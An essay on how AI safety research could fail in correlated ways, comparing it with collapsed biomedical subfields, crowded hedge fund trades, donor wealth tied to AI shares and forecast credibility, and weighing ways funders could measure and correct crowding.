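*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares several alignment techniques with a list of conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concludes that many of these conditions apply to several techniques. But the techniques vary enough that the paper recommends prioritizing those that fail under different conditions from the rest. The comparison is theoretical, so it can't show how often the techniques would fail together in practice.

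Kidd had the same concern in 2023 when he called for research agendas with "decorrelated failure modes". Decorrelating failures was one of five reasons he gave for having more alignment teams work in parallel. Another was that timelines might be too short for the existing teams to try one idea after another. So although a belief in short timelines draws people towards a single scenario, it is also a reason to try many methods within that scenario.

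More teams won't help much if they all think alike. Kidd argued that the field mainly lacked people able to lead research, and that good mentors were the best way to produce them. But if three mentors train the leaders of ten new teams, those teams may have only three sets of assumptions among them. Kidd's advice was "Download, but don't defer", meaning that people should learn how their mentor thinks and then criticise it. He reported that participants in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, had usefully criticised their mentors' agendas.

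### Biomedical topics that collapsed

Researchers usually learn gradually that an assumption was false, so it is hard to count how often whole topics fail. In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) looked for sudden drops in citations, which are easier to see. They followed 28,504 biomedical subfields up to 2019, each made up of papers closely related to one paper by a leading scientist. Every year they compared a subfield's citations with those of two years earlier, and scaled the change by how much that subfield's citations normally varied. They counted a subfield as collapsed if the change was among the worst 0.5% and its citations then kept falling on average. By this definition, 4,480 subfields collapsed, or about 16%.

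Kang and colleagues tried to predict the collapses with a diffusion index, which measures how far a subfield's ideas have spread. They used a language-processing method to place papers on a map, where papers by people who work together or share collaborators are close together. The distance between two papers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their positions. A subfield's social diffusion is the average distance between its papers and the papers that cited them over the past two years. If nearly all the citations come from the authors' own circle, the index is low, however many citations there are. A second map, based on subject matter, gives an index of scientific diffusion.

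Among the least socially diffused tenth of subfields, 77.5% had avoided a collapse by age 20, compared with 86.3% of the middle group and 90.9% of the most diffused tenth. After adjusting for factors such as size, growth and past citations, the odds of collapse were 74% higher for a subfield one standard deviation below average in social diffusion than for one the same distance above. For scientific diffusion, the difference was about 50%. Kang and colleagues suggest that people in close-knit groups use the same assumptions, methods and materials, so outsiders often can't reproduce their findings. If so, these subfields resemble the ten projects that share one assumption, but the study measured only who cited whom.

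Their main example is research on cardiac stem cells. In 2002 a team led by Piero Anversa reported evidence of stem cells in the heart that might repair muscle after a heart attack. The paper had 887 citations by the end of 2019, more than half of them from its first five years, and the citations never spread measurably further from the team's circle. Anversa and his collaborators also had a lot of influence over the field, with seats on the editorial boards of leading heart journals and on panels that reviewed grants. Other researchers couldn't replicate the work. In 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data.

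For comparison, a paper from 2000 on cancer immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack tumours, received only 12% of its 2,469 citations in its first five years. But the researchers citing it came from further and further away, and two pioneers of immunotherapy won a Nobel Prize in 2018.

A subfield's citations can fall because its researchers answered their question, because a better technique replaced theirs, or because its findings became so familiar that people stopped citing them. A fall therefore doesn't prove that the subfield was wrong. Most collapses don't involve fraud, and having a retracted paper didn't reliably predict a collapse. But work from the collapsed subfields was less likely to lead to clinical applications, which suggests that researchers had promised too much for some of it.

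Low diffusion isn't always a bad sign. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that small, close-knit groups may be needed to start risky projects, and more than three-quarters of the least diffused subfields had not collapsed by age 20.

### Why researchers don't have to sell

These collapses didn't produce anything like a loss spiral. Papers in more than 80% of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants afterwards, with a median of six by the end of 2019. New grants peaked about seven years before the collapse and then declined. At that rate, they would have stopped within three years of the collapse, but they fell much more slowly. LTCM lost most of its capital in a few weeks, whereas in biomedicine money may stay with a failing topic for too long.

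A loss spiral needs lenders who can demand cash when a position loses value, and researchers have no such lenders. A team whose experiment fails doesn't have to pay back part of last year's grant, and nobody reprices its project every day. A funder may refuse to renew the grant, but usually only when it ends, so the team has time to finish its work or publish what went wrong.

A loss spiral also needs each sale to hurt the other holders. When a fund sells bonds, it lowers the value of the bonds other funds hold, even if the borrower is sound. But if three of ten teams working on ways to detect deception in AI models give up, the other seven teams' methods work as well as they did before.

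People can lose confidence in a result even when it is true. After Anversa's work lost credibility, researchers who had used more rigorous methods and found reproducible mechanisms also suffered. More broadly, Kang and colleagues found that scientists who published in a subfield shortly before it collapsed produced fewer papers over the next five and ten years than those who had entered it earlier. The collapse may have damaged their reputations or forced them to spend time changing topic, but late entrants may also differ from earlier ones in other ways.

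### Donors whose wealth depends on AI shares

Ten projects with different assumptions can still fail together if their money comes from the same source. In the comments on the post on uncorrelated bets, the commenter from Founders Pledge praised Sam Bankman-Fried for setting up his own Future Fund instead of adding to Open Philanthropy's budget, partly to avoid making bets that were too correlated. The Future Fund did give grant decisions to different people, but its money came from Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, and the fund ended when that business collapsed in November 2022.

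AI safety now depends heavily on a few funders, and some of their wealth comes from AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, he and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, and its value changes quickly. The table shows what the founders' pledge is worth at the share prices in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

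| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November (offer price) | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 25 November (low) | $73.85 | about $100 billion |
| 3 December (record) | $122.18 | about $165 billion |

The pledge's value rose by about $65 billion in eight days. Many of Anthropic's employees, who may also become large donors, can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. A charity that hires people now in the hope of receiving this money is betting on AI shares, even if it owns none.

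Donors can reduce this risk by selling their AI shares, but how much depends on what they buy instead. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, and the Nasdaq Composite 17.9%. According to The National's *Anthropic's post-IPO slide shows hype not enough to ease AI investor fears* (2026), bitcoin reached its lowest level in more than two years during the same sell-off, and gold its lowest in more than a year. Donors who had switched to either could have lost money along with those who kept AI shares, while cash would have kept its value.

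Some donors keep AI shares on purpose so that they will have more to give if AI advances quickly, though less if it doesn't, a strategy known as mission hedging. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and a dollar does twice as much good if it arrives early. A donor who has $100 million in either case can expect to do as much good as $150 million would if AI arrived late. If the donor instead holds shares that will be worth $150 million if AI arrives early and $50 million if it arrives late, the figure rises to $175 million. But the donor then has a financial interest in the companies whose products they worry about.

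The hedge also fails if AI shares fall for reasons largely unrelated to the pace of AI progress. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the November losses partly to debt-financed data centres, proposed tariffs and higher inflation. Nvidia's shares also fell because of a scandal involving its chief executive and reports of an investigation into its accounts. These events can leave donors with less money even if AI's arrival date hasn't changed. If expensive borrowing slows the construction of data centres, AI may arrive somewhat later, which would give researchers a little more time.

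A fall in share prices affects researchers more slowly than a margin call affects a fund. A foundation with $1 billion, half of it in AI shares, might give away 10% of its assets each year. If those shares lose half their value, the foundation has $750 million and its annual budget drops from $100 million to $75 million. It can keep its existing promises and cut new grants gradually, unless it has borrowed against the shares. Those cuts don't push AI shares down further, so they don't start a spiral. But researchers preparing for 2028 and those preparing for 2040 may lose funding in the same year, and the other funders they could turn to may have lost money too.

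### When a forecast date passes

The field could also lose credibility if AI takes longer than people think the field predicted. Kokotajlo, for example, gives 2028 as the single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts, but he sees only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. Even if his probabilities are right, 2028 will probably pass without it, and people who remember only the year will think he was wrong.

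A forecast like this should lose little credibility if its date passes without such AI. Suppose an official thinks Kokotajlo and a sceptic, who gives a 5% chance of such AI by the same date, are equally likely to be right. If the date passes without it, the official should lower the chance that Kokotajlo is right from 50% to 43%. If the official wrongly believes that Kokotajlo gave a 95% chance, that figure should fall to 5% instead. So most of the lost credibility would come from people treating a broad forecast as a firm prediction.

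If one researcher predicts transformative AI too early, others could lose credibility too. Journalists and politicians may not remember who gave which date, so officials may stop listening even to someone who always expected it in 2040. If AI progress slows, AI shares may fall, donors may have less to give and forecast dates may pass, all within a year or two. People who warned about AI might then look as if they had fallen for a bubble, which would make it harder to pass new laws. The slowdown would give researchers more time, but they might have less money and influence.

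Researchers can limit this damage by giving a range instead of a single year. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. If it hasn't arrived by January 2031, that statement won't have been wrong.

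## Research has no price: how crowding can be noticed and corrected

Investors can often tell from prices that a trade is getting crowded. Suppose a newly issued government bond usually costs $2 more than a similar one issued a few months earlier, and this year the gap is only $1. Other investors have probably already bought the cheaper bond and sold the more expensive one short, so a newcomer can expect about half the usual profit. The newcomer doesn't need to know who the others are. Anyone who enters anyway and turns out to be wrong will start to lose money within days.

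Researchers get neither warning. If 90 people study how to detect lies by AI models, no gap shrinks as each one joins. Researchers also can't profit from noticing that a topic is too full, whereas an investor can short overpriced assets and buy neglected ones, which moves both prices in the right direction. They can only stay away or try to persuade others to.

Researchers learn fairly quickly whether a method works on today's models, but they may never learn whether it prevented a catastrophe. Suppose a safety method is equally likely to work or to be useless, and that if it works, it cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from 10% to 9%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, an observer should raise their estimate of the chance that the method works from 50% to only 50.3%. That is a single result, whereas a fund can judge a strategy by about 250 daily results a year.

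### Trades without an anchor

Prices don't always help investors either. Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, points out that for many "unanchored" strategies, a trader can't know how many others are entering the same trade at the same time. For example, a momentum trader who buys a share because it has risen by 20% has no estimate of what it is worth, and so no price at which to stop buying.

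Crowding seems to affect trades with an anchor differently from those without one. CXO Advisory's *Effects of Factor Crowding* summarises a 2019 paper on shares, commodities and currencies that used data from 2000 to 2018. After signs of heavy crowding, momentum-type strategies did worse and value-type strategies did better, much as Lou and Polk found for US shares.

Even with an anchor, investors can misread a gap, because a wide one can mean either that few investors have found a trade or that many are getting out of it. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud's *Whales or minnows?* discusses a run of poor returns from buying cheap shares and shorting expensive ones, which many people blamed on crowding. If too much money had come in, the difference in valuation between the two groups should have shrunk. Instead, it had widened over five years, measured by price relative to book value. Bouchaud, who chairs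 the investment firm Capital Fund Management, suspected that investors were leaving. He estimated that withdrawals of $250 billion over a year would cost a typical leveraged portfolio of this kind about 20% through price impact alone, though he had no real evidence that such withdrawals had happened.

A research topic is more like a momentum trade than a pair of bonds. Newcomers see capable people and new grants arriving, but can't easily tell how much of this is due to the topic's promise and how much to other newcomers who reasoned as they did.

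### How investors look for a crowd

Since prices aren't enough, investors also try to measure crowds directly. They can compare the holdings that large US institutions report every quarter, but institutions have 45 days to file. As Convex Trade's *equity factor crowding dispersion* notes, data available in mid-November shows what they held on 30 September. The whole crisis of August 2007 was shorter than that delay. Short interest, the number of a company's shares that investors have sold short, covers some of what these reports leave out, but doesn't show which funds are short.

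Prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades, can see positions much sooner. But each bank sees only its own clients' positions, and Convex Trade warns that the banks' usual data may miss positions in swaps, which pay a share's return to someone who doesn't own it. Some firms pool data to get a wider view. Hazeltree's *Hedge Funds Shift Positioning in October Amid Sharp Rotation* (2026) uses anonymised positions from more than 700 funds in about 16,000 securities. For every fund that was short the chipmaker AMD, 1.18 funds owned it in September and 0.94 in October. Hazeltree's crowding score counts funds regardless of position size. It ranks each security against others of similar size and region, so no score would change if funds crowded equally into everything.

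Bouchaud describes a way to detect crowding without reports from funds. An analyst works out which shares a follower of some strategy would buy and sell on a given day, then checks whether the market's buy and sell orders were unbalanced in the same direction. Researchers at his firm used this method and found that momentum had become more crowded over ten years. They also estimated that trading alongside so many others cost nearly all of the strategy's profit. But the method can detect crowding only in strategies that somebody has thought to reconstruct.

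The BlackRock researchers take the opposite approach. According to Morningstar, they identify institutions that are larger, more passive and slower to trade than the median, and count everyone else's holdings as crowded. Between 2014 and September 2023, the return linked to this measure was −1.1% a year, steady enough to be hard to dismiss as chance. But "everyone else" includes households, so a share owned by thousands of unconnected households can look as crowded as one owned by thirty similar hedge funds.

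Perras and Wagner don't use holdings at all. If each company has a weight w in an index of N companies, their measure is the sum over all companies of

w × ln(N × w).

The measure is zero when all the companies have equal weight. For the S&P 500, it would be about 6.2 if one company made up the whole index. It averaged 0.78 between 1990 and 2024 and reached its highest value, 1.21, at the end of 2024. The index was then about as diversified as 150 companies of equal size, compared with 269 when the measure was at its lowest. The measure depends only on the companies' weights, so it would be the same whether one fund or ten million households owned the shares.

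A huge company held mostly by index funds can raise Perras and Wagner's crowding measure and still count as uncrowded under BlackRock's. Which measure to use depends on whether an investor worries more about owning too much of one company or about other holders selling at the same time.

### What regulators can see

Regulators can see some of what funds hide from each other. Many US hedge fund advisers file a confidential report, Form PF, which helps regulators monitor borrowing, exposures and signs of stress, according to Finance Magnates' *SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%*. A regulator who adds up the filings might discover that forty funds have borrowed to make much the same bet, even though each fund knows only its own position.

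Regulators may soon collect less data from fund advisers. They adopted rules in 2024 that required more detail, but CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* postpones them from October 2026 to July 2027, the fourth delay. Taft's *SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission Reverse Course on Form PF Amendments* describes a proposal to raise the size at which an adviser has to file from $150 million to $1 billion, which could let about 1,700 advisers stop filing. Twenty advisers with $900 million each could then hold $18 billion of the same assets without appearing in the data.

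The confidential reports also weren't enough when Aschenbrenner's fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. In August the SEC subpoenaed banks to find out how the fund had traded and borrowed, according to *Jane Street’s US$15 billion loss prompts Fed, BoE scrutiny* in The Business Times. The trading firm Jane Street had lost $15 billion in July, partly because of the fund's troubles. The Financial Times reported in September that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were asking banks about their exposure to large trading firms, though Reuters couldn't verify this.

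Nobody in AI safety has a regulator's powers. A large funder is more like a prime broker, since it sees the proposals sent to it, including those it rejects, but not those sent elsewhere. Funders could pool anonymised applications, as Hazeltree pools positions.

### What could take the place of a price

Citations are easy to collect, but they partly measure a topic's popularity. Suppose every paper cites 20 of the previous year's papers on its topic. If the topic grows from 30 papers a year to 90, the earlier papers get an average of 60 citations each, whatever their quality. If it shrinks from 90 to 30, they get an average of fewer than 7. Practical use may not be a clear measure either. Lowery and colleagues found that papers on heavily studied genes were cited more often than papers on neglected genes in clinical studies, but less often in companies' patents.

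Counting the people and money behind each scenario would be a better start. Many researchers couldn't say which timeline their work assumes, so a survey could ask whether they would continue their project if they knew transformative AI would arrive by 2029, and whether they would if they knew it wouldn't arrive before 2040. Anyone who answers yes to both isn't betting on either timeline. The count wouldn't show how good the work is or how many people will join later.

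The count would also be easy to manipulate once money depended on it. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers work on short timelines, and a funder offers extra money for long-timeline work. If 15 of the 70 rewrite their proposals but carry on with the same research, the count changes to 55 and 45, almost exactly the best split in the earlier example, while the actual split is still 70 and 30.

Even an honest count could lead the field to overcorrect. If it shows 90 people on short timelines and 10 on long ones, all 90 have a reason to move. If 80 of them switch in the same year, the field ends up just as lopsided in the other direction. They face the problem Stein describes, because they don't know how many others are moving at the same time. A funder could avoid this by moving people in stages and repeating the count after each one.

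Grant rejection rates can mislead as a measure of crowding. Suppose a funder rejects 80 of 100 short-timeline proposals and 10 of 20 long-timeline ones. The short-timeline side seems to have too many applicants, but the 80 may have been poor proposals, and people with good long-timeline projects may not have applied because they expected rejection. Comparing the best rejected proposals on each side would be more useful, because the next dollar would fund those. Funders can also inflate rejection rates by inviting weak applications to look selective, and applicants can inflate them by sending the same idea to several funders.

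Experts could judge marginal value directly by saying in which of two topics another $1 million would do more good. But they know most about the topics they work on, which are also the topics they gain most from praising. A funder could ask them to rate only other people's topics, although friends could still agree to rate each other's highly. Experts may also share the same mistakes, and then, as with the summit survey, averaging more answers helps little.

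Forecasts of results come closest to a price, especially if the forecasters bet money. A funder could ask forecasters for the chance that, by the end of 2028, someone will publish a method that catches 90% of the lies in a fixed test. Suppose they give this a 60% chance with the current ten teams and 61% with an eleventh. For a second problem, they give a 20% chance with two teams and 26% with three. If the two problems are equally valuable to solve, the next team should work on the second one.

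Bets on research results suit short-timeline work better, since few people will tie up money until 2045. Nobody could collect on a bet that civilisation will end, so forecasters would have to bet on test results, which may have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. Teams could also propose tests they know they can pass, or bet on themselves to make their project look promising.

### Corrections in finance

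Investors sometimes reduce crowding on their own. Perras and Wagner found that when the S&P 500 was already highly concentrated, a rise in expected volatility tended to make it less concentrated the next month. This result rests on only about 42 months of data. When the index was only moderately concentrated, a rise in expected volatility tended to have the opposite effect.

A fund can also limit its own size. *Hedge funds' troubles reveal the risks of hot money* (Rubinstein, 2026), a column in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that the hedge fund Walleye Capital closed part of its share-trading business and returned some money to investors after its losses in October 2026. But one fund's restraint may do little to reduce crowding. In the earlier worked example, a fund that declines to put in the fourth billion gives up $20 million, and another fund will take its place. Returning money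 also doesn't make a fund safer if it keeps its positions the same size, as LTCM apparently did in 1997.

Funds can also avoid crowded shares, and MSCI's *Crowd Control, Momentum and Concentrated Markets* shows managers how to use its crowding score to do so. But if many managers follow the same score, they will all sell the same shares when the score rises. Bouchaud suggests choosing versions of a strategy whose trades differ from the crowd's.

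Other corrections make forced sales less likely. Stein argues that an investor may borrow an amount that suits it but makes a severe crash more likely for everyone, and that capital regulation can help in some cases. The Bank of England is preparing rules for the market in which hedge funds borrow against UK government bonds, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*. Funds can also restrict withdrawals. Rubinstein reports that clients have committed about a third of Citadel's capital for rolling periods of two years. This protects the fund from sudden withdrawals but not from lenders' demands for more collateral.

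Researchers don't face margin calls, so limits on borrowing have no counterpart in AI safety. A multi-year grant, however, resembles a commitment from a fund's clients. It protects a slow project if short timelines come into fashion, but also makes it easier to stay on a topic after bad news.

### Corrections in research

A large funder could correct an uneven split directly by setting a budget for each scenario and choosing the best proposals within each. Coefficient Giving is big enough to move much of the field this way. The main objection is that nearly everyone would follow a single allocator's mistake. The table uses the earlier example, where the best split is 56 to 44, to show how much of the field each of five funders would waste if it controlled all the money.

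| Share that the funder gives to short timelines | Share of the field wasted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 32% |
| 70% | 4% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 40% | 5% |
| 30% | 14% |

A field that depended on one of these funders, picked at random, would waste 11% on average. If it had all five, equally large, 56% of their combined money would go to short timelines and almost nothing would be wasted. These funders' errors cancel unusually well, but some cancelling is likely whenever funders make independent mistakes. If all five hired from the same circle and put 85% into short timelines, they would waste 21%, the same as a single funder with that view.

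Independent funders also react to one another. If a small foundation starts paying for long-timeline work, a larger one may decide the work no longer needs its support and withdraw the same amount. The small foundation would then have changed who pays for the work but not how much of it gets done.

Funders could instead offer rewards for work on neglected topics. Lowery and colleagues note that prizes may encourage exploration but concentrate risk. Suppose 20 teams compete for a $1 million prize and each spends $40,000. The average team gains $10,000, but 19 of the 20 lose their $40,000, so people without savings may not enter. Paying salaries in advance removes that risk, but it attracts people who only relabel their existing work, and some of the topics it supports will be neglected because earlier researchers found nothing there.

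People can also specialise by role, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. Suppose a safety researcher inside an AI company can do 4 units of good a year on short timelines or 1 on long ones, while a student can do 0.5 or 2. If both split their time equally, together they achieve 2.25 units on short timelines and 1.5 on long ones. If the researcher works only on short timelines and the student only on long ones, they achieve 4 and 2. They can see this without knowing how many other people work on each timeline. But specialisation doesn't determine how many company researchers or students there should be, and if most of the jobs are in AI companies, most of the work may still go to short timelines.

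Trying to make a field more diverse can also lead funders to support weak projects just because they are different. The more uneven the field is, the weaker a project on the neglected side can be and still deserve funding. In the earlier example, with a 90 to 10 split, the next person does seven times as much good working on long timelines as on short ones, so a long-timeline project a third as good as its short-timeline rival should still win. With a 70 to 30 split, the advantage is only 1.8 times, so a long-timeline project half as good should lose.
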